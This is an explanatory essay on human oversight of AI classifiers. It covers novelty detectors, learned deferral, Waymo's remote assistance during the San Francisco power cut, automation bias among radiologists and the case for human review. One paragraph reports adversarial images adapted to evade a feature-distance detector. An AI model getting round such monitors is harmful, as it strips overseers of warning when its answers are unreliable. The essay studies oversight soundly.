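Large logits give a low energy, which counts as a sign that the image is familiar. Suppose one image has logits of 10, 5 and 5 for dog, cat and bear, and a second has 5, 0 and 0. Both get a probability of 98.7% for "dog", because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But the energy is about −10 for the first image and −5 for the second, so a threshold of −7 would flag only the second as unfamiliar.

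Engineers can also compare an image with the training images directly. One of the network's last layers describes each image by a list of features, f(x). For every category c, they calculate the average list μ_c over the training set, and they also calculate the features' covariance matrix, S. The score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest category:

d(x) = min over c of √((f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c))

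With a single feature, this is the number of standard deviations between the image and the average of the nearest category.

A toy network with one feature, t, shows how a model can be confident about something it was never trained on. Its logits are t/2 for "dog" and −t/2 for "cat". Dogs in the training set have values of t around 3 and cats around −3, with a standard deviation of 1, so a typical dog gets a probability of 95%. If a picture of a tractor has t = 10, the network classifies it as a dog with a probability of 99.995%. Training only had to put dogs and cats on opposite sides of a boundary, and confidence keeps rising with distance from that boundary, even where there were no training images.

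The energy score fails on the tractor too. It drops from about −1.5 for the typical dog to −5 for the tractor, which makes the tractor look more familiar than a dog. The feature distance flags the tractor, which is 7 standard deviations from the average dog, but it can only detect differences that the features record. A tractor with t = 3 would pass as an ordinary dog on all three scores.

Something similar happens in real networks, at least with images designed to cause it. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered pictures heavily while keeping the network confident. Top-class probability and energy flagged none of these pictures, while feature distance flagged all of them until the attack was adapted to evade it.

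These scores also differ in what they measure. Feature distance measures how unusual an image is, and the model may still classify an unusual image correctly. Top-class probability is closer to an estimate of whether the answer is right, so it can flag an ordinary image that is hard to classify. For deferral, the likelihood of an error matters more than how unusual the image is, but the estimate of that likelihood is least reliable on unusual images.

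### A worked example of routing

Engineers usually set the threshold on familiar images, because they have few or no examples of the contexts the system will meet later. Borji, for instance, set it to flag 5% of familiar images. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar images the detector will catch.

Suppose a system receives 10,000 images, 5% of them novel. The model is right on 95% of familiar images and 60% of novel ones, and the person is right on 90% of both kinds. A detector flags 80% of the novel images and 5% of the familiar ones. The person classifies the flagged images without help from the model.

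| Images | Number | Who answers | Accuracy | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, not flagged | 9,025 | Model | 95% | 8,573.8 |
| Familiar, flagged | 475 | Person | 90% | 427.5 |
| Novel, not flagged | 100 | Model | 60% | 60.0 |
| Novel, flagged | 400 | Person | 90% | 360.0 |
| All | 10,000 | | 94.2% | 9,421.3 |

The model alone would be right on 93.3% of the images, so passing 875 of them to the person raises accuracy by about one percentage point. The person gets 120 more of the flagged novel images right than the model would have, but about 24 fewer of the flagged familiar ones.

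If the person is right on only 60% of novel images, the gain of 120 disappears and the loss of 24 remains. Accuracy is then 93.0%, lower than the model's alone. With these numbers, routing helps only if the person is right on at least 66% of the flagged novel images. The person's overall accuracy doesn't show whether they meet that threshold, because it is measured almost entirely on familiar images.

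Whether routing helps also depends on how common novel images are. If they make up 1% of images instead of 5%, the detector flags 575 images, of which only 80 are novel, and the gains and losses cancel out almost exactly. A detector that is useful in a changing environment can therefore waste the person's time in a stable one.

The example assumes that the flagged familiar images are of average difficulty, so the model would have been right on 95% of them. A detector based on confidence would probably flag harder ones. If the model were right on 70% of the flagged familiar images and the person on 80%, with everything else the same, routing would reach 94.9% accuracy. The assumption about novel images could be wrong in the other direction, since people and models may find the same ones hard.

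### Learned deferral

A novelty detector flags unfamiliar cases regardless of who will receive them. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018), one of the origins of learned deferral, addressed this by training the model on the person's answers as well as the correct ones. The loss includes the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the cases it passes on, so the model learns to pass on a case when the person's expected error is lower than its own.

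Mozannar and Sontag turned this into a simple change to an ordinary classifier in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). They added one output, "defer", alongside the usual categories. For an image with the correct label y, the loss is

−log p_y − [person is right] · log p_defer

where the bracket is 1 if the person's answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't. Training therefore raises the "defer" output on the kinds of image that the person usually gets right. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, minimising this loss leads to the best possible rule, which is to defer when

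P(person is right | x) > max_k P(y = k | x)

If the model's best category has a 70% chance of being correct and the person has a 90% chance, the case goes to the person. If the person has only a 60% chance, the model keeps the case, however unfamiliar it is. In the routing example, a system that could tell the two groups apart perfectly would pass on only the 500 novel images and reach 94.8% accuracy. If the person were right on only 60% of novel images, the system would gain nothing by passing any on.

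The system has to estimate both probabilities from its training data, so in a new context the deferral rule can fail along with the classifier whose mistakes it is supposed to catch. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) tested this on photographs of the back of the eye with moderate blur or noise added. Blur had little effect on performance, but noise reduced it more noticeably.

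The learned methods also became harder to control. They have a setting that penalises deferring to a person, and lowering the penalty should make the system defer more often. On the altered photographs, lowering it sometimes made the system defer less often when the classifier and the deferral rule were trained together. A method that trains them in two stages relied on shortcuts, as it had on unaltered photographs. The paper concludes that learned deferral performs poorly on out-of-distribution images and that this limits its practical use. It also notes that its training set already contained most naturally occurring image defects, so the researchers used artificial damage to represent a new context. They also used photographs from a camera absent from the training data.

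The person's accuracy can also change. A radiologist may tire during a shift or improve over a year, while the deferral rule still relies on the accuracy measured during training. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, gave the part of the system that decides when to defer a record of the person's recent results, so that it could predict changes in their accuracy. They report that it adapted better than earlier methods in image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection.

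*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a system that keeps updating the rule while in use. In an experiment with artificial data and three simulated experts, the system sent few cases to the weakest expert and changed whom it asked when the experts' strengths shifted.

Both approaches require fairly prompt feedback on whether the person was right. This is realistic for some tasks, but not for mammograms judged normal, where the answer can take years. Both also deal mainly with changes in the person. If a new scanner makes the images unfamiliar to everyone, the person's recent results on the old scanner are a poor guide to their accuracy on the new one.

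### CoDoC, a medical deferral system

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham et al., 2023) describes CoDoC, a Google system that applies deferral to medical scans. CoDoC uses the score that an existing diagnostic model gives each scan, not the scan itself. From past cases, it learns the scores at which clinicians were more reliable than the model. It sends new scans with those scores to clinicians and accepts the model's answer for the rest.

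The team tested CoDoC on past mammograms from a British screening programme, where two readers normally assess each one and an arbitration step settles disagreements. Compared with that arrangement, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives at the same rate of missed cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial models the team tried.

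These results are good, but they come from stored records, not live use. A rule based on one score also has a weakness under a shift, because the same score can start to mean something else. In Blum and colleagues' study, for example, Philips mammograms received low scores. If a clinic had sent only the mammograms above the study's threshold to a radiologist, nobody would have looked at 12 of the 35 cancers from that device. CoDoC's rule is more flexible than a single cut-off, but it would need Philips cases with known outcomes to learn that low scores from that device are less reassuring.

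### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

A radiologist can usually read a deferred mammogram an hour later without harm, but a driverless taxi stopped at a junction needs a response much sooner. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, employs remote workers who answer queries sent by cars that can't resolve a situation alone.

Waymo's chief safety officer told a US Senate committee in February 2026 that these workers only provide guidance, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino 'response agents' for help*. They don't steer or brake. NDTV's *Waymo Reveals Its Driverless Cars Are "Guided" By Remote Workers In Philippines* reports from the same hearing that the car can follow or reject their input. But if a car asks for confirmation at a traffic light without power, it waits until it gets an answer, so the worker is in the loop for that decision, in Baum and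 Laux's sense.

Deferral of this kind depends on requests arriving at a rate the person can manage. In the routing example, the person receives 875 of 10,000 images. If a sudden change made half of the images novel, the same detector would flag 4,250. The detector would be working correctly, but the person would have almost five times as much work just when human review was most needed.

### The San Francisco power cut

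On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog that slowed the answers.

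In January, Waymo (2026) gave more detail in answers to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. Some lights were already dark at noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers took longer. The company suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic. The percentage offers limited reassurance, because a car that blocked a junction for half an hour and then drove on counts as a success.

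How quickly a backlog grows depends on the number of people answering. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and The Straits Times put the whole fleet at about 2,500 cars. If all 70 work at once, there is roughly one assistant for every 36 cars. If each request takes a minute to answer and 100 arrive every minute, the assistants will fall behind by 30 requests a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars will be waiting, and the last of them will wait more than four minutes for an answer.

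Stopping is usually the safe choice for a car that can't get an answer, but here it caused problems. Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped in the middle of junctions, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Some robotaxis also blocked each other. Stanford CIS notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

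### What the city found

San Francisco gave its own account in February 2026 in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments. Together they identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because the cars still had to get off the streets.

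One disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another held up a bus or tram for 41 minutes, and others blocked firefighters, including some on their way to the substation fire that had caused the outage. The city says that it can't always separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage, and that its figures are probably too low because staff had more urgent work than recording incidents.

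The hotline that emergency workers use to reach Waymo was also overloaded, for the same reason that the staff who help the cars were short of time. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline had had similar trouble on a smaller scale in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls without an effective response.

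At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption. The summary by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports at least 63 manual retrievals, two of them by emergency workers. However, the city's February filing reports that emergency workers moved at least four cars. The SFCTA summary also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that seems to be the number of stops. Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars, or when it would increase its capacity to respond.

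Waymo's remedies mainly reduce how many requests the cars send. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives cars there more context. An automatic alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Reducing requests is sensible during power cuts, especially as the cars handled most dark signals without trouble. But it means the cars will handle more cases without a person in conditions that used to prompt a check, and a blackout setting won't help with other kinds of emergency.

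Outside experts wanted broader measures. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, who called for rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophe. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted companies to prove they could handle an earthquake. The city asked for emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, and for joint exercises to test them.

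State regulators had not clearly taken up these requests by September 2026. In August, CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed ruling in the proceeding where the city had filed its comments, covers matters such as permits, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but its list of issues doesn't include emergency planning or remote assistance.

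### When there is no time to ask

In November 2026, California ordered Waymo off its freeways because of an "imminent hazard", and the company then withdrew its cars from freeways across the country (KTVU: *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), the journalist Andrew Hawkins describes one car that drove into a construction site without braking and another that came very close to a highway patrol officer after failing to detect some of the officer's hand signals. He thinks most human drivers would have had no problem in either situation.

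Remote assistance is a poor safeguard against such errors. A car that doesn't detect anything unusual won't request help, so adding staff wouldn't solve the problem. When a car does request help, the delay matters much more at freeway speed, as Hawkins points out. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 31 metres every second, so an answer that takes five seconds arrives after more than 150 metres. Before then, the car has to brake or steer without the person's guidance.

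## How well people correct a machine's decisions

A radiologist usually has time to disagree with a machine, unlike a remote assistant helping a self-driving car on a freeway. But seeing the machine's answer may change how she judges an image. The earlier estimates of how many of a model's errors a person can catch assumed that the person hadn't seen the model's answer.

### Judging with the answer on the screen

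*Reader bias in breast cancer screening* lists three ways to use AI on mammograms. The software can replace one of the two radiologists who normally read each image, so that the other still judges independently. It can sort the images by risk before anybody reads them. Or it can advise the radiologist before she decides.

When people see a machine's advice before they decide, their check on it can be weakened by anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer they see even when they examine the case themselves. It can also lead to automation bias, in which people accept the machine's answer when their own judgement or other evidence should have overruled it.

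Suppose the person in the earlier example, who was right on 64% of the model's errors, accepts the model's answer without thinking on a random half of the images. She corrects only 32% of the errors. A second ImageNet network would correct about as many, so using a person no longer has an advantage, even though her eyesight and training are as good as before.

### Automation bias in reading scans

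In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured how wrong advice affects radiologists. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which sorts mammograms by how suspicious they look. Each came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly, as reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

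| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers were 37 percentage points less accurate when the suggestions were wrong than when they were correct. This gap combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any help from correct ones, so it doesn't show how far the readers fell below their unaided accuracy. According to the review, the suggestions were simulated, so the experiment measures how people respond to what they believe is AI advice.

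Relying on a machine to the same degree can help or harm, depending on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose a very experienced radiologist would rate 75% of mammograms correctly without help. By the figures in the table, a system that is wrong 5% of the time would increase her accuracy to 80.5%. If a new scanner raised the system's error rate to 30% and she relied on it as much as before, her accuracy would fall to 71.3%, which is lower than without the system.

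Wrong advice seems to affect how people look at an image as well as what they conclude. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, dropped from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly reported no cancer. They also looked at these cases less often and for less time.

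False alarms mislead people too, though perhaps not experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans with a false alarm as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23.3% when they saw the alarm. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable with or without it. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

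In routine screening, a radiologist would also see far fewer mistakes than Dratsch and colleagues' participants did. In a large Swedish trial described below, about one woman in 600 was diagnosed with a cancer that screening had not detected, either before the next round or within two years. A radiologist who checks a good system's all-clears may see hundreds of correct ones for every missed cancer, and it is hard to stay attentive when mistakes are so rare. Dratsch and colleagues' experiment can't measure this effect, because almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong.

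### Whether a person and a machine beat the better of the two

Automation bias doesn't prove that people and machines do badly together, since correct advice could help more than wrong advice harms. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. All of them measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. The team expressed each comparison as Hedges' g:

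g = (mean of the combination − mean of the comparison group) / standard deviation

with a small correction for sample size. A g of 0.5 means that the combination did better by half a standard deviation.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

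Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with a study that used the same procedure for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people who saw the AI's answer 90%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's, assuming that the errors of people and AI were unrelated. When exactly one of the two would have been right alone, people judging hotel reviews ended up with the right answer about 60% of the time, but they needed 69% to match the AI's accuracy. With birds, people managed about 86%, well above the 61% they needed to match their own unaided accuracy.

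Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the explanation may be simpler. If people start from their own answer and only sometimes switch to the AI's, they need only a few good switches to improve on their own accuracy, but many more to match a more accurate AI.

If models overtake people on novel images, adding a person can lower accuracy. On the artificially distorted images of LAION-C, the model EVA-02 averaged 67% accuracy and the average person 47%. If their errors were unrelated, a person with the final say would have to choose correctly in 70% of the cases where exactly one of them was right, just to match the model alone. If their errors overlapped more than chance would predict, with an error consistency (κ) of 0.2, the person would have to choose correctly in 75% of those cases. Nobody has measured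 whether people can do that on these images, but people judging hotel reviews fell well short.

The negative average needs some caution because the experiments differed enormously and about 85% of the comparisons came from tasks with a fixed set of options. In tasks where people created something, people and machines together did slightly better than either alone, though the gain could be due to chance. The standard is also slightly too strict, because it uses the better of two measured averages and luck partly determines which is higher. For a hospital that cannot let software decide alone, the improvement over unaided people is the more relevant result.

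### Later reviews

Results with newer systems are not clearly different. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023, which could have been a sign of improvement. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found much the same pattern as before in 420 newer papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35).

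AI agents carried out this review, from the search for papers to the extraction of the numbers. The team checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may be wrong. The agreement with the 2024 result is reassuring, but it does not rule out an error that affects only the comparison with AI alone.

The review *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* reports that AI alone found 89% of the patients with fractures, people reading scans without AI found 83%, and people reading them with AI found 88%. All three correctly cleared 92% or 93% of the patients without a fracture. Readers did better with AI than without it, but there is no sign that they improved on the results of AI alone. Only three studies tested readers with AI, and they didn't necessarily use the same scans as the other studies.

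### Cases that are unfamiliar to the machine

Most of these experiments used cases like those in the AI's training data, where a machine is most likely to be right. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, suspected that this made people look less useful than they are. For each task, they therefore tested people on cases both like and unlike the training data.

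Two of the tasks were to predict from a short profile whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial (the ICPSR data) or reoffend within two years (COMPAS). The third was to guess a person's profession from a biography. Liu and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers, not deep networks, on older defendants and longer biographies. The unfamiliar cases were defendants under 25 or 26 and biographies of fewer than 281 characters. For each task, they recruited 1,296 people online, who each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The table shows the percentage accuracy of people and AI working separately.

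| Task | People, familiar | AI, familiar | People, unfamiliar | AI, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial (ICPSR) | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

In both tasks about defendants, people also did worse on the cases that were new to the AI. Young defendants are not new to people, but they seem harder to predict. People could therefore add little to the AI's predictions, even where it had lost most of its advantage over them.

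On familiar cases, people with help from the AI did worse than the AI alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases, the gap shrank, but people still didn't reliably beat the AI. They sometimes did slightly better in the tasks about defendants, by margins that could be due to chance, and still did worse in the task about biographies. The gap shrank at least partly because the AI got worse, so this is weak support for involving people in unfamiliar cases.

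The experiment gives little evidence that people notice when a case is unusual for the machine. Participants agreed with the AI about 10 percentage points less often on young defendants, but this doesn't show that they distrusted its advice, because people who never saw the AI's answers also matched them less often on these cases. With biographies, agreement was slightly higher on the unusual cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that short texts left people unsure, so they turned to the AI, although an overseer should be more wary of it on unusual cases.

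Liu and colleagues randomly assigned people to see or not see the AI's prediction for each case. Those who saw it agreed more often with the AI's wrong answers, including on unfamiliar cases. For biographies, people who saw the predictions were still more accurate overall, because the AI was much more accurate than they were. For defendants, seeing the predictions made no significant difference to accuracy.

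None of the tasks involved images, and the participants were crowd workers, not judges, so the results may not apply to a radiologist using an unfamiliar scanner. She might recognise a strange-looking image at once. But a barely visible change, such as the one from the software upgrade that multiplied one screening program's recalls, would give her no more warning than a defendant's age gave the crowd workers.

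### A screening trial with good results

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, shows that AI and radiologists can work well together in routine care. It assigned 105,934 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a system in which AI sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and also helped them find suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the final results:

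| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed by screening and diagnosed later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in the rate of cancers missed by screening could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI did not make this rate much worse. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites earlier reports on the trial, which found that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers found by 29%.

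MASAI is consistent with the experiments on automation bias. Radiologists may well have accepted some wrong advice, but the benefits of using the software outweighed the harm in the conditions of the trial. The trial can't show whether the radiologists improved on the software, because no group had its mammograms read by AI alone. In the terms of the meta-analyses, its result is a gain over people alone.

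### Loss of skill

Routine use of AI could also make people worse at the task itself. This would matter even for a system that hands difficult cases to a person without showing its own answer, because that person would be less capable of deciding them.

The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues. It measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. According to The Hospitalist, the centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then performed some colonoscopies with it and some without. The study compared the 1,443 examinations performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

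The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, HMP Global Learning Network reports, with a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times as high as before. But other things may also have changed between the two periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

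Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The share of examinations in which inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards.

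The two studies may both be right, because the Polish one measured doctors who were still using AI for some of their patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the effect may be temporary. A doctor who is used to seeing a box around each polyp might search less actively on days without the software, but return to searching actively once it is permanently removed.

The Norwegian study also doesn't rule out a loss of skill. The inexperienced doctors gained over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times those before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This overlaps with the Polish interval of 0.53 to 0.89, although the two intervals are for different measures.

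### Arrangements that help, and what they cost

The most obvious protection against anchoring is for the person to record a judgement before seeing the machine's answer. This keeps the first judgement independent and gives the hospital a record of how accurate its staff are without help, so it could detect a loss of skill.

Forming a judgement before seeing an AI's advice doesn't stop people from deferring to it afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, junior radiologists rated mammograms alone and then reconsidered them with AI. When they changed a rating, they sometimes said the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and sometimes that they trusted its judgement more than their own. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. AI advice can make a person surer of an answer without making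 it more likely to be right.

Judging first also takes time, because the person has to read every image in full. Most of the time that AI might save is lost, and disagreements then need a second look. If a person and a model are each right on 80% of images, with a κ of 0.2, they disagree on at least a quarter of all images. A hospital that worked this way would find it hard to also cut reading work by 44%, as in MASAI.

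Some evidence also counts against keeping the person's judgement separate from the machine's. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. Handing over is not the same as having the person judge before seeing the AI's output, but the finding is a reason to test in each setting which should come first.

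Dividing a task between a person and an AI may be more promising than having both do all of it. *AutoAnalysis* found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the studies may also have differed in other ways. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis fixed such a division in advance, too few to show a reliable gain. MASAI partly divided the work, since the AI decided how many radiologists should read each mammogram.

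People may also need to learn when the machine is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants were told the correct answer after each case in only ten of them. When people got both this feedback and explanations from the AI, the person and the AI together tended to outperform the better of the two working alone (g = 0.30), although the estimate is uncertain. With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31). None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could be responsible.

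Explanations alone can slow people down without improving their decisions. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people who could change a defendant's details and watch the prediction change took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others. They were no more accurate, although in the tasks about defendants they found the AI's help more useful. Feedback requires somebody to find out the correct answers. For mammograms judged normal, those answers come so late that radiologists with a new scanner would have to work for a long time without learning which of the software's all-clears were wrong.

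## Which arguments for human oversight depend on the gap

The argument that people should handle unfamiliar cases because they generalise better than machines has four premises:

1. People are more accurate than the model on novel cases.
2. Somebody or something can pick out those cases.
3. A person can act on them in time.
4. The machine's answer doesn't distort the person's judgement.

If all four conditions hold for a task, passing its novel cases to a person makes the decisions more accurate. Few tasks clearly satisfy all of them. But some other reasons for human oversight would remain even if models matched people on every kind of image.

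### Testing the premises

Whether people are more accurate than models on novel cases depends on the task. In 2024, people recognised rotated objects better than most models did, and specialists are still better at naming cell types. But the average person does worse than EVA-02 on pictures covered in stickers, and people had no real advantage over a simple classifier in predicting what young defendants would do. Where people have no advantage, passing cases to them can lower accuracy unless there is a good way to choose between their answers and the model's.

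Picking out novel cases is easy when the change is on record. A hospital knows which scanner took each mammogram, so it can send every image from a new scanner to its radiologists without any novelty detector. A change that leaves the images looking almost the same is much harder to notice. If nobody can pick out the novel cases, a person has to check every case or a random sample. Checking every case takes a lot of time, and the errors may be so rare that the person misses them. Checking a sample can show that the error rate has risen, but it leaves most of the individual errors uncorrected.

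The time available for human oversight varies by task. A radiologist can review a mammogram an hour later, but a car on a freeway can't wait that long for help. Office work can also leave overseers little time. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, told the Financial Times that human overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review (Ford School, 2025). When nobody can answer in time, as happened with Waymo's remote assistants during the San Francisco power cut, safety depends on what the machine does while it waits.

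Whether the premise about distorted judgement holds depends more on how the person and the machine work together than on the task. It holds if the person decides without seeing the machine's answer, but the experiments on automation bias found that it often fails when software shows a suggestion first. Such software can still do more good than harm, but a hospital can't predict the result from how accurate its radiologists are on their own.

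Shortcomings at each stage multiply. If the stages are unrelated, the share of the model's errors on novel cases that a person corrects is

d · t · a · k

where d is the share of these errors that the system flags, t the share of flagged cases that a person reaches in time, a the share that she would get right alone, and k the share of those on which she keeps to her own answer after seeing the machine's. Suppose the system flags 80%, she reaches 90% in time, she would be right on 64%, and she keeps to her own answer half the time. She then corrects 23% of the errors. A perfect detector would raise this only to 29%, whereas hiding the machine's answer from her would raise it to 46%. (The formula leaves out the correct answers that she overturns.)

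### Accountability and disagreement about aims

Someone who loses a benefit or a job because of an automated decision may want to know why, show that the file is wrong, and reach a person with the authority to change the result. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In many of the cases where it allows them, people can ask for a human to step in and contest the outcome themselves.

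Better models don't remove the need for human oversight. A system that is right 99% of the time is still wrong about one person in a hundred, and that person often knows something the system had no access to. This is mainly an argument for a proper appeal after the decision. It doesn't require a person to check every case beforehand, and such a check is a poor substitute for an appeal. In the United States, keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard for government AI. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, questions the assumption that human review of the output is enough to preserve accountability. If the reviewer has no time or authority to disagree, the public has somebody to blame but little chance of a different result.

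Accuracy tests also take the right answer for granted, while people may disagree about what a system should aim for. Suppose a screening program estimates that a woman has cancer with probability p. If a missed cancer does M units of harm and an unnecessary recall does F, she should be recalled when

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, the risk threshold for recall is about 2%. If it is 20 times as bad, the threshold is about 4.8%. A woman with a 3% risk would be recalled under the first judgement but not the second, and even a perfect estimate of her risk wouldn't show which judgement is right. So people should choose the threshold, and patients should probably have a say in it. But once they have chosen it, this argument is not a reason for a radiologist to review each mammogram.

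### Failures shared by many copies

Suppose 100 clinics each have a 2% chance per year of a serious fault in how they read mammograms. If the faults are unrelated, about two clinics a year will have one, and the chance that ten or more do is about 1 in 30,000. If all 100 use the same program and any fault is in the program, the expected number is still two, but there is a 2% chance each year that all 100 clinics will have the fault at once. People can reduce that risk without being more accurate than the program, as long as they make different mistakes.

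If 100 clinics use the same program, having different radiologists check its output only partly spreads the risk of error. People often make the same mistakes as each other, and radiologists who accept the program's suggestions will repeat its errors in all 100 clinics. Using several different models would also spread the risk, though networks trained on similar data share many errors.

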